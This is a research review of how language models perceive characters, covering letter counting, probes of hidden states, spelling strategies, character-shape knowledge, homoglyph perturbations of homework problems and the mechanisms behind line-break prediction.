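A probe can often predict a count without any information about how many times the letter occurs. Words in which a letter occurs three times tend to be long, so word length is a clue in a set with equal numbers of each answer. Acharya and colleagues found that length alone predicted the right count 43.9% of the time in their first counting test, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. Probes on hidden states beat the best predictor based only on such surface clues in just 2 of 16 models.

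Matching the lengths didn't solve the problem, because two other clues remained:

- The letter in the question predicted the count 46% of the time. About half of the questions with the answer 3 were about the letter e.
- The number of repeats, meaning the word's length minus its number of different letters, predicted the count 59% of the time. In a word without repeats, no letter can occur more than once.

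Acharya and colleagues then built a version that removes all three clues by matching word lengths, using only words with exactly two repeats, and balancing which letters the questions ask about. For example, "letter" and "eleven" both have six letters, four of them different, which leaves two repeats. Yet l occurs once in each word, t occurs twice in "letter", and e occurs three times in "eleven".

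In this version, the best surface predictor, which uses only the set of letters in the word, scored 40.4%. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probes outscored it in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 25.9 points. Without examples, they outscored the corresponding baseline in all 16. So models encode something about the count itself. About half of this margin was present even when the prompt didn't ask for a count.

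On the redesigned count tasks, the probes beat the models' own answers by only about 10 to 15 points, and the gap was similar at every model size. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, probes at the word's last token led by over 40 points. The two studies used different prompts and words, but shortcuts probably explain part of the larger gap. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, which removes the clue that the question gives, but they don't describe matching words for length or repeats. They left out control tasks because no test word appeared in the training data. That prevents memorisation, but a probe that relies on word length works just as well on new words.

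### Counting separate items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested counting with items that were not hidden inside tokens. They gave models rows of identical items with a separator between them, such as a, a, a, and asked how many there were. They lengthened the rows one item at a time and found the point beyond which a model no longer gave the exact count most of the time.

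Across 205 models, the median counting limit was 50 items. Claude Fable 5, one of the stronger models tested, reached 317, and no model got beyond 627. A ten-letter word is far below the typical limit, so most models should be able to count three r's once the letters are separate. But the limit depends heavily on the format. One leading model counted up to 89 a's when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§).

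Dai and Fan also probed six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and could read the count at every depth they tested. When the true count exceeded a model's limit, the probe's reading from the earliest layer still rose with it, while the reading from the last layer fell. This resembles Datta and colleagues' result. However, the count in a row of identical items is also the length of the row, so the probe may have been reading position. Changing the readable count at the end of the prompt didn't change the answers, but shifting it at all the item positions in the middle layers did in three of the six models, which is evidence that those three use it.

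Step-by-step reasoning didn't help with this task overall. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with it on. Their explanation is that the items are identical, so a model that writes "37 so far" can't find the 37th a again. Written steps should be much more useful for the letters within a word, because they differ and each has a place in the spelling.

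### Spelling the word out

Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", and a model is asked how many r's the word contains. To answer without writing out any steps, the model has to retrieve the number of r's in each token (zero, one and two), add the numbers, and carry the total to the position where it answers.

If it first writes the word letter by letter, each letter becomes a separate token:

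| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

All three r's now have the same token number, so the model can recognise them without knowing what was inside "berry". If it also writes the running count, each step needs only the previous count and one new letter. The last column gives the answer, 3, and the table also shows that the last r is in position 9. Opper's *How many r are in strawberry* includes an example in which Claude Fable 5 used this method, spelling the word and finding r's in the third, eighth and ninth positions.

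The method can still fail if the model drops one letter of a double while spelling, or spells the word and then guesses the total. The voice model may have made the second mistake with "seventeen".

Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, doubts that tokens explain the mistakes, because "strawberry" is so common that its tokens must be familiar. This is a good argument against the idea that the letters are missing, at least for common words. It is weaker against the other two explanations, since a model can spell a word without having its letter counts ready to use.

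A model can avoid the problem by writing code, such as "strawberry".count("r"), for a separate program to run. The tokenizer turns the model's tokens back into characters before the program receives them, so the model doesn't need to know the letters. Uzan and Pinter mention both spelling and code as remedies but don't measure them. The model still has to copy the text correctly. Dai and Fan found that two models made errors when copying rows of more than a few hundred identical items into a tool call, but ordinary words are far shorter than that.

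### English words and random strings

If models did well on letter tasks because they had learned facts about familiar words, they should do worse on random strings. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested this in October 2026 with eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They paired English words with random strings of the same lengths. One task asked for the length of the string and another whether it contained a given letter. These are some of the results without reasoning, after four worked examples, in percent:

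| Model | Length, English | Length, random | Contains letter, English | Contains letter, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 75.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.0 | 97.0 | 93.5 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

Random strings were easier than English, except for the smallest model on the length task. Across all tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those. Larni and colleagues attribute this to shorter tokens. A token covers an average of 3.2 characters in English but only 1.9 in random strings, because tokenizers have few entries for random letter sequences, so fewer characters are hidden inside each token.

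They also report that, without reasoning or worked examples, accuracy at giving the length of English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. This does little to support their explanation, because words with more tokens are usually longer, and length makes the task harder anyway. If the main difficulty were that letters are hidden inside tokens, single-token words such as "terminal" should be hard, but models nearly always got them right. The comparison between English and random strings of equal length is better evidence.

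The probes in *SubTokenTest* gave the opposite order. In Qwen2.5-7B, letter counts were easiest to decode from normal words and special symbols, harder from misspelled words and hardest from random letters. The probes read only the last token's position, so random strings may make individual letters easier for the model to identify but harder to combine at that position.

The larger models in the table correctly judged whether an English word contained a given letter over 98% of the time. This also weakens the first explanation, because the models could nearly always use information about which letters were present.

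### What step-by-step reasoning adds

*SubTokenTest* covers ten practical tasks that depend on individual characters. Some involve text on a grid, while others use ordinary strings. In one of the string tasks, the model gets a list of keystrokes, including backspaces, and must produce the final text. In another, it must restore words in which symbols replace some letters, such as α for a. In the table, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and GPT-5 reason before they answer, and "low" and "high" are settings for how much o4-mini reasons. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

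| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild text from keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein codes | 77 | 85 | 86 | 98 | 97 |
| Mask digits in card and phone numbers | 54 | 96 | 86 | 88 | 98 |
| Restore altered letters | 70 | 77 | 20 | 47 | 91 |
| Write and read ciphers | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 | 40 |

The two o4-mini columns give the cleanest comparison because the model is the same. More reasoning improved every score, though ciphers and restoring letters remained hard. Reasoning also took many more tokens, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging 2,102 per keystroke question compared with 21 for DeepSeek-V3.

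Reasoning helped small models much less. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did worse on most tasks than an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. When the researchers forced it to reason for set numbers of tokens on the biological codes, its answers improved as the number rose to about 1,000 to 2,000, then got worse.

Larni and colleagues also found that reasoning had mixed effects. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes better with reasoning when the prompt had no worked examples (95.5% against 91.9%), but worse when it had four (88.6% against 95.2%). Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same with and without reasoning. With four examples, its scores on four of the six tasks were identical to a tenth of a point, so turning reasoning on may have changed its output very little.

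Every model did poorly on the *SyntaxBench* task that asks for the text between two character positions in a document. GPT-OSS-20B was right 6.75% of the time, and no other model was right more than 0.5% of the time with four worked examples. The limit on output may partly explain this. The English documents average 2,128 characters, and writing out that many characters with a number beside each takes at least 4,256 tokens. The models could write only 2,048 tokens without reasoning and 8,192 with it.

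### The strongest models of late 2026

*CharBench*, *SubTokenTest* and *SyntaxBench* don't include GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, so the evidence on the strongest current models is indirect. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, measures how consistently 18 models answer 544 prompts that people find easy. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with every answer right on just over 92% of the question groups. The 18 models' remaining failures were concentrated in basic visual perception, where more reasoning helped little. The overall score is good evidence that top models are reliable on simple questions, but it doesn't measure letter counting separately.

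Evidence on letter counting comes mostly from single conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple...* (2026) reports that when a journalist then tried "cranberry" with GPT-5.5, the model counted two r's instead of three. Cambridge Mathematics' *Can AI really do maths or is it just guessing cleverly* describes models that are right about "strawberry" but wrong when someone deliberately misspells it. A correct answer for "strawberry" may therefore be partly memorised, and it is poor evidence that a model can count letters in general.

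Strong models probably count letters in ordinary words almost perfectly when they spell the word out with a running count or use code. GPT-5 could already follow much longer sequences of keystrokes, and to use code a model only has to copy the word accurately. Models probably still make occasional mistakes when they answer immediately, but nobody has measured how often the newest ones do.

Users also can't always tell which model is answering. The voice assistant in the "seventeen" clip said it was running on GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee later explained that it was an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so.

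## What characters look like

A model can know that "dog" contains an o without knowing that an o is round. The probes and counting tests so far have measured knowledge of spelling, not shape. Knowledge of shape includes facts about single characters, such as that b is a mirror image of d or that Latin a and Cyrillic а look the same. Pictures built from many characters depend on layout instead.

A token carries no information about shape. The tokenizer gives Latin a and Cyrillic а different numbers, so their embeddings start out as unrelated rows of random values. Two long rows of random values almost always have a cosine similarity close to zero. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (Xiang and Guan, 2026) measured this similarity for Chinese characters that share a visible part. Early in training, their token embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.002, compared with 0.27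 for embeddings computed from pictures of the characters. Training on text brings two rows closer only if the characters occur in similar contexts. Latin a and Cyrillic а seldom do, because one appears mostly in languages such as English and the other in languages such as Russian.

### How text could teach shapes

A text-only model could still learn about shapes from at least four kinds of text.

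The most obvious source of information about what characters look like is written description, as in handwriting lessons and guides to fonts. Early chatbots could repeat such descriptions but not reason from them. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, quote a model that correctly described H as two vertical lines joined by a horizontal one, then denied that its top half mirrors its bottom half. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2023), in *A blind spot for large language models*, asked ChatGPT about the capitals O, H, I, R, A and D. ChatGPT called all six symmetric both from top to bottom and from left to right, which is true only of the first three. GPT-4 was right about R but said D was symmetric from left to right instead of from top to bottom. These models probably learned what they knew from descriptions in their training text, but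 neither paper tested that.

Unicode's official character names are a second possible source. A name such as "Latin small letter a with grave" links an accented letter to the plain one. But names follow a letter's identity or sound, which can point to the wrong shape:

| Cyrillic letter | Unicode name | Latin letter with a similar sound | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| р | Cyrillic small letter er | r | p |
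| с | Cyrillic small letter es | s | c |
| Н | Cyrillic capital letter en | N | H |
| и | Cyrillic small letter i | i | a reversed n |

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) listed the 20 characters closest to each letter, once by name and once by image. On average, the two lists shared only four or five characters. Language models may learn something about shape from these names, but this is conjecture.

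People online swap characters for lookalikes, as in "n00b" or "w!k!p3d!4". A model that learns to treat "n00b" like "noob" has learned that 0 can stand for o. It can learn this without knowing anything about the characters' shapes, just as it can learn that 2 stands for "to" because people use the two interchangeably, even though that swap is based on sound.

Scanning errors are the fourth source. Programs that turn scanned pages into text often mistake a character for one that looks similar. *Quantifying Character Similarity with Vision Transformers* (Yang, Arora and colleagues, 2023) used this tendency to match the names of Japanese companies across two scanned lists. The matches were right 73.1% of the time when every changed character counted equally, and 82.4% when a swap between lookalikes counted as a smaller change, so the errors do follow shape. Scanned text could therefore teach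 a model about lookalikes that nobody writes about, but no experiment here tests whether language models learn from it.

### Lookalike swaps and embeddings made from images

Eger and colleagues tested how much lookalike characters harm language systems. Their program replaced each character in a text with probability p, choosing from up to 20 similar-looking characters. At p = 0.4, a five-letter word has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of staying intact.

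Six people tried to restore the original sentences. Even at p = 0.8, they got at least 93% of the characters right on average. When the program only added accents, they restored 75% of sentences perfectly, about the same as when they copied unaltered text (72.5%).

The language systems of the time did far worse. At p = 0.4, three programs that label parts of speech fell below 60% of their normal scores. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% at p = 0.1, and the largest drop on any task was 82%. A classifier for abusive comments did best, losing 30% at p = 0.9, though random guesses earn half marks on its measure. The comparison with people is loose, because the people restored letters while the programs did other tasks. But the gap is real, because someone who can restore a sentence can also understand it.

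Part of the problem was that the systems' character embeddings held almost no visual information. In a model trained on a billion words, the closest character to e was é, but most of its other nearest neighbors were unrelated Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Many of those characters probably occurred rarely or never in the English training text, so this is weak evidence about models trained on the whole web.

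Eger and colleagues then built embeddings from images. They drew each character on a 24 × 24 pixel grid and listed the brightness of each pixel, which gives 576 numbers. If a font draws Latin a and Cyrillic а identically, both get the same 576 numbers. But the method is sensitive to size and position, so the numbers for a small raised s are not similar to those for an ordinary s.

These embeddings helped a lot with pronunciation but slightly lowered scores for parts of speech. They worked better when combined with training on altered text. With half the characters replaced, that training alone recovered about 12 percentage points of the normal part-of-speech score, and adding the image embeddings raised the gain to about 20. The network evidently needed training to use the character shapes in its input.

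A simpler method replaced each unusual character with the standard letter whose image was closest, whereas Unicode normalisation uses fixed tables. This method almost completely repaired text with added accents, but the combined method usually did better on more varied swaps. No method restored normal performance when p was high.

### The parts of Chinese characters

Chinese characters are a stronger test of what a model knows about shape because most are made of visible parts in a particular arrangement. The character 花 (huā, "flower") has 艹, which indicates a plant, above 化 (huà), which indicates the approximate pronunciation. A typical tokenizer replaces 花 with a number that contains no information about either part.

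Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024), in *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, collected 14,648 characters and asked models to name their parts in order, which the authors call radicals. For 4,651 of the characters, they also asked which of eight layouts applies, such as top to bottom or left to right. Some models received only the typed character, and others also received a picture of it. These are some of the scores, in percent:

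| Model | Layout | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3, text only | 23.7 | 70.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4, text only | 35.4 | 57.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude-3, with picture | 23.7 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, with picture | 23.3 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Ernie-4, with picture | 54.3 | 41.0 | 34.2 |
| Always the most common answer | 52.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

The text-only models often identified the first part correctly, but this may not reflect knowledge of its shape. The first part often signals the meaning, so a model that has learned that 花 means "flower" can guess the plant sign. Wu and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also suggest that the training data included text about radicals. The second part is harder to guess from meaning, and the models almost always got it wrong. Every text-only model scored lower on layout, the most visual of these questions, than a program that always gives the most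 common answer.

Claude-3 did better on the number of pen strokes. Its text-only answers were off by 1.3 strokes on average, compared with 3.1 for the baseline. But dictionaries list stroke counts, so it could have memorised many of them.

The results with pictures are hard to interpret. Adding pictures lowered Claude-3's score on the first part from 70.0% to 8.8%, but GPT-3.5's score fell from 52.1% to 5.2% when it was asked to reason step by step without pictures. The form of the prompt may therefore have caused much of Claude-3's drop. Ernie-4, a Chinese model from Baidu, did better with pictures, but its percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 39 characters.

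PIXEL, a model that reads all text as images, scored 84.6 on layout after training on the task, although it had previously seen only English. Models can also learn layout without images. Wu and Yan (2026), in *CNM-BERT*, trained ordinary token-based models on the same dataset, and one version of BERT scored 88.6 on layout and 80.5 on parts for characters it had not seen in that training. The two layout scores may not use the same formula, but training on the task clearly explains much of PIXEL's lead over the chatbots.

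The BERT result is the closest thing here to evidence about internal representations. The input is a single character, so the model's information about a new one must come from the embedding it learned earlier from ordinary text. Scores fell to 12.4 and 6.1 for characters missing from the vocabulary, which are all replaced by the same "unknown" token. Wu and Yan's follow-up experiment gives 34.2 instead of 12.4 for what seems to be the same layout test, and they don't explain the difference. With either figure, the model does much better when the character has its own embedding.

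The embedding need not hold anything visual, though. Characters with related meanings often share a part, and many parts have a usual place. For example, the plant sign goes on top and the hand sign 扌 goes on the left. A model could infer the part from the meaning, and the layout from the part, without representing any shapes. Wu and Yan report no control that predicts layout from meaning alone.

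Unicode sorts its main block of Chinese characters by radical, so 打 (hit), 拍 (pat) and 拉 (pull), which all have the hand radical, have nearby code points and begin with the same byte in UTF-8. A tokenizer that splits rare characters into bytes therefore gives the model another clue, though a weak one, about the characters' parts.

A model can learn from text about characters what their tokens leave out, as Claude-3 probably did with stroke counts. Wu and Yan argue that larger models can't close the gap because the input doesn't contain the characters' structure. That is true for an "unknown" token but too strong in general.

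Models may gain little from learning the shapes of characters when the task is to predict ordinary text. Xiang and Guan trained models to predict the next Chinese character, using either tokens or pictures of 8 × 8 pixels as input. After 0.4% of training, the picture model was right 12.3% of the time and the token model 5.8%. By the end, both were right about 39% of the time. This resembles the finding that correct spellings add little to a model's ability to predict text. *One Image, No Tokens* (2026) found a more lasting benefit. Peak accuracy was 21% higher when a model received a line of Chinese as a single image, but the English version of the test showed no such advantage.

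### Lookalikes in homework problems

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, tried to write homework questions that students could read but chatbots would get wrong. Simply swapping characters for lookalikes mostly failed. Chatbots could prove that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational even when lookalikes had replaced much of the question. They also solved it when the word "rational" was missing, because they knew the textbook problem and supplied the missing word. A correct answer to a disguised question is therefore poor evidence that a model recognised the lookalikes.

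The researchers then changed the problems slightly so that answering from memory would give the wrong answer. In one problem, they replaced x with 7x and swapped the 7 for a lookalike that Gemini could not identify when asked directly. ChatGPT answered the original question about x. In a puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a lookalike of 6, and Gemini still started with 8 gallons.

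The chatbots recognised some lookalikes of a digit but missed others that people can easily read. Context also affected how the chatbots read a lookalike. When four lookalikes of 7 replaced the 1s in a sum, ChatGPT took them all for π. When there was only one, it read a 1, as in the textbook, and remarked that some symbols hadn't displayed properly. Someone reading by shape would see a 7 each time. These errors suggest that the models had learned certain pairs of characters and guessed the rest from context.

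Alexander and colleagues got wrong answers to all 69 questions they tried, after an average of 1.54 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.67 with Gemini. They picked characters that the models had already failed to identify and kept trying until an answer was wrong, so the result doesn't show that the chatbots never recognise lookalikes. They report a minimum of zero replaced characters, so rewording alone was apparently enough for at least one question.

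### Typed letters and models that also take images

Newer models can reason about the shapes of familiar letters. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave people and models typed instructions such as these: imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. Of the 60 items, 48 were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. These are mean scores out of 5:

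| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| 100 people | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL, which also takes images | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3, text only | 1.58 |

The best models do better than people, and the items are new, so the models can't be recalling whole answers by rote. They could still be reasoning from memorised descriptions, such as "a D has a straight side and a curved side". That explanation fits the large benefit from longer reasoning and the fact that drawing the steps didn't help o3. Capital letters are also among the shapes that people describe most often, so success with a D is weak evidence that a model knows what an obscure lookalike of 7 looks like.

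It is still unclear whether models that accept images apply what they learn about shapes from them to typed text. The top models in the table all accept images, but they also differ from the weaker ones in many other ways. The fairest comparison is between the two Qwen models, whose scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Both scored so low that the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from images.

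Much of what a model learns from pictures of letters may not carry over to typed letters, because the two enter the model by different routes. A picture of the letter "a" goes through an image encoder, a separate network that turns pixels into lists of numbers for the language model. A typed "a" goes through the embedding table instead. Training would have to link the two in the layers they share.

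*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) suggests that information about a character's shape can stay in the visual part of a model. The paper tested models on pictures of text that people can read but models often miss. Probes for which Chinese character was present scored 0.718 before extra training and 0.975 after it, where guessing scores 0.5. Adapting only the visual part of the model worked better than adapting only the language part. The experiment did not test typed text.

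### Telling memorised pairs from knowledge of shape

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether Cyrillic а looks like Latin a may have learned this from text that says so. Security guides often mention this pair, and the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters. To test whether a model has learned what characters look like, a researcher needs lookalikes that nobody has written about.

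One way to run such a test would be:

1. Draw thousands of characters as images and measure how similar each pair looks.
2. Pick pairs that look alike but are missing from the published lists and do not replace each other in ordinary text.
3. For each pair, add a third character that looks different but is equally common and no further away in sound, meaning and code point.
4. Type all three characters without any context and ask which of the other two looks more like the first.

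A model that has memorised pairs should do well on famous lookalikes and score about 50% on the new ones. A model that relies on names or sounds should match Cyrillic р with r instead of p. Only a model that has learned something about shape should beat chance on the new pairs. Chinese is a good source of new pairs because Unicode's list covers only structurally identical Chinese characters, as Yang, Arora and colleagues note. It leaves out pairs such as 土 (earth) and 士 (scholar), which differ in the length of two strokes. Learners know that pair well, so the test would need rarer ones.

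There is little direct evidence about whether text-only models represent the shapes of characters internally. Most of the studies above measured only the models' answers, and Wu and Yan's result may reflect meaning rather than shape. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) studied sound, but its method is a good template for studying shape. It trained probes at every layer to predict the pronunciation of 2,300 characters, compared them with probes trained on shuffled labels, and varied whether the prompt asked about pronunciation, meaning or neither. A similar study of shape could train probes to predict visual similarity and test them on whole families of related characters left out of training, so that the probes could rely less on meaning. Researchers would then have to alter the shape information inside the model and check whether its judgements about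 similar-looking characters change.

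## Where characters sit on the page

Recognising a picture made of text takes more than knowing what each character looks like. The reader also has to know which characters are next to each other, as in this cat:

```
 /\_/\
( o.o )
 > ^ <
```

On the page, the underscore, the full stop and the caret (^) are all in the fourth column. A language model receives the drawing as one sequence, in which the full stop comes seven characters after the underscore and the caret comes eight characters after the full stop. The distances differ because the lines have different lengths, so the model can't find the character above by always looking back the same distance. If lines are 150 characters long and tokens average four characters, a character comes about 37 tokens after the one directly above it.

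Tokens don't carry a column number either. To work out a character's column, a model has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last line break. To line up two rows, it has to do this for both. Most research has looked at the easier problem of deciding when a line is full, which needs only one such sum.

### Three steps to a line break

Emails, source code and court rulings often break every line before it passes a fixed width. A model trained on such text must also predict the line breaks, each of which is a newline character with its own token. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their company, Anthropic, does this. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The width isn't given in the text, but by the third line the model predicted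 line breaks in the right places with high probability.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples has a limit of 50 characters. Its third line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". If each word is one token, including the space before it, the lengths add up like this:

| Token | element | with | atomic | number | 13 | , | also | called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
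| Length | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Characters so far | 7 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 42 |

The model then needs two more steps:

1. Compare the count with the line width: 50 − 42 = 8 characters are left.
2. Compare what is left with the next word: "aluminum" and its space need 9 characters, so the model should break the line.

In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin". The word and its space take only 4 characters, so they fit, and the line ends at 46 characters.

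The model also has to infer the limit. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. The second line doesn't narrow this down. If the limit were 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit. Gurnee and colleagues didn't establish how the model combines the widths of earlier lines. It might use the longest one, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

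### How the model estimates the count

The character count starts from the token embeddings, which encode how many characters each token has. However, when Acharya and colleagues probed at the word, they found hardly any information about its length beyond what its set of letters reveals.

The model starts from a rough token count instead of simply adding these lengths. A handful of attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer, do most of the calculation. For the first several tokens of a line, each of these heads attends to the previous newline. After that it spreads its attention over recent tokens, so whether it still attends to the newline roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this into characters at about four per token, then raises the estimate if the recent tokens are longer than average or lowers it if they are shorter.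 In the example, eight tokens would give 8 × 4 = 32 characters, and the correction would have to add the other ten.

Each head gives only a crude estimate, but the heads switch away from the newline at different points, so their sum is much more precise. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Five heads in the first layer reached 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

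### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues broke the hidden states down into features, using a tool similar to the sparse autoencoders used on Gemma. Ten of these features track the count, and each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55. Neighbouring ranges overlap, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

The ten features lie along a continuous curve. To draw it, the researchers averaged the hidden states early in the network for each count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points. Each point has many coordinates, but six directions capture 95% of the variance between them. In those six dimensions, the points form a twisting curve that partly resembles a helix.

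A coiled curve keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish in only a few dimensions. On a straight line, they would be too close together to tell apart unless the line were extremely long. Giving each count its own direction would take up 150 dimensions that the model could use for other information.

The count is still imprecise after the second layer, where probes for the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters, more than "tin" and its space take up. The representation sharpens in the following layers, so the final decision can be more accurate than this early estimate.

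### How attention compares the count with the width

The model stores the width of each earlier line at the newline that ends it, along a second curve. To work out how much room is left, an attention head has to compare the current token's place on the first curve with the newline's place on the second.

A head does this by computing a list of numbers called the query from the current token and a list called the key from each earlier token. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the more the head attends to that earlier token.

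A simplified version with a single circle shows how this can measure distance. Suppose that one full turn covers 150 characters, or 2.4° per character, and that the head rotates the current count forward by 8 characters before making the comparison. Then

score = cos(2.4° × (width − count − 8))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when 8 characters are left. This happens at 42 characters in a 50-character line and at 92 in a 100-character line, so the same head works for any width. If the character count and line width were each stored along a straight line, the score would be their product, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the text line.

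But with one circle, the peak is very broad. After 20 characters of a 50-character line, 30 are left, and the score is still cos(2.4° × 22) ≈ 0.60. The real curve's extra dimensions narrow the peak.

Gurnee and colleagues found several such heads, each with a different offset. One gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but the others gave different outputs for these two cases. The sum of three heads' outputs gave a clear estimate of the number of characters left at every distance that matters.

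The last comparison takes place near the end of the network, where the room left on the line and the length of the likely next word lie along almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, it ranks the pair correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model predicts the wrong next word.

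### Changing the count

Two interventions show that the model uses the information measured in its hidden states. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of the count curve from an early layer. For comparison, they separately removed the same number of random directions. Removing the count curve's directions made predictions much worse where the next token was a newline but hardly changed them elsewhere.

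In the second, they replaced the count of 42 at "called" with another count, c:

new hidden state = old hidden state − average state for 42 + average state for c

They made this change in three neighbouring early layers and made a matching change at the previous word. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the estimate of the room left on the line also worked. The model behaved as if the line had a different length, which is strong evidence that it uses both the curve and the estimate.

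### Strings that disrupt the count

Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In git diffs, which list changes to a program's files, they attend to the marker "@@" instead. This is reasonable because the text after the marker may need its own count.

Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length. The heads then attended partly to "@@", and the model, which had given the line break a probability of 0.79, no longer reliably predicted it. The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had only a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few, including ">>", "}}" and "||", badly disrupted the prediction, and most of these are used in code or to separate pieces of text. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to have larger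 effects.

"@@" also misled the model when it had to say which of two lines was shorter. It tended to choose the line with "@@" in it, unless the text after the marker was longer than the whole other line. This is what would happen if the model started counting at the marker, as it does in the kind of text where "@@" means "start counting here". Gurnee and colleagues call these errors "visual illusions", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

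### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals, so it matters whether open models work the same way. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on web text with 150-character lines. The table gives the share of line breaks that each model predicted, the layer where a linear probe best recovered the character count, and the probe's R² at that layer.

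| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 |

Even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than Pythia 410M, a smaller model, so the training text probably matters more than size here. The count is about equally easy to read from both Pythia models, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks. The smaller one apparently encodes the count without making full use of it, or has trouble with a later step.

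In the open models, linear probes read the count best in later layers and did less well than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a probe already reached 0.985 after the second layer. The curve is also simpler in the open models, with three dimensions capturing over 93% of the variance in all of them except GPT-2.

The second difference may be partly due to the test. T-Tech used only one line width, so the characters so far and the characters left always added up to about 150. A probe trained on such text could be detecting either count. T-Tech also didn't change the hidden states, so its results show only that the models encode the position.

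In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the curve by removing its three main dimensions at the fifth layer. The model's line breaks then missed their target by far more characters, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. Llama therefore uses the curve to place line breaks, but it doesn't place them very accurately. At widths of up to 300 characters, its line breaks missed by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when the prompt contained only one to three earlier lines of the same width.

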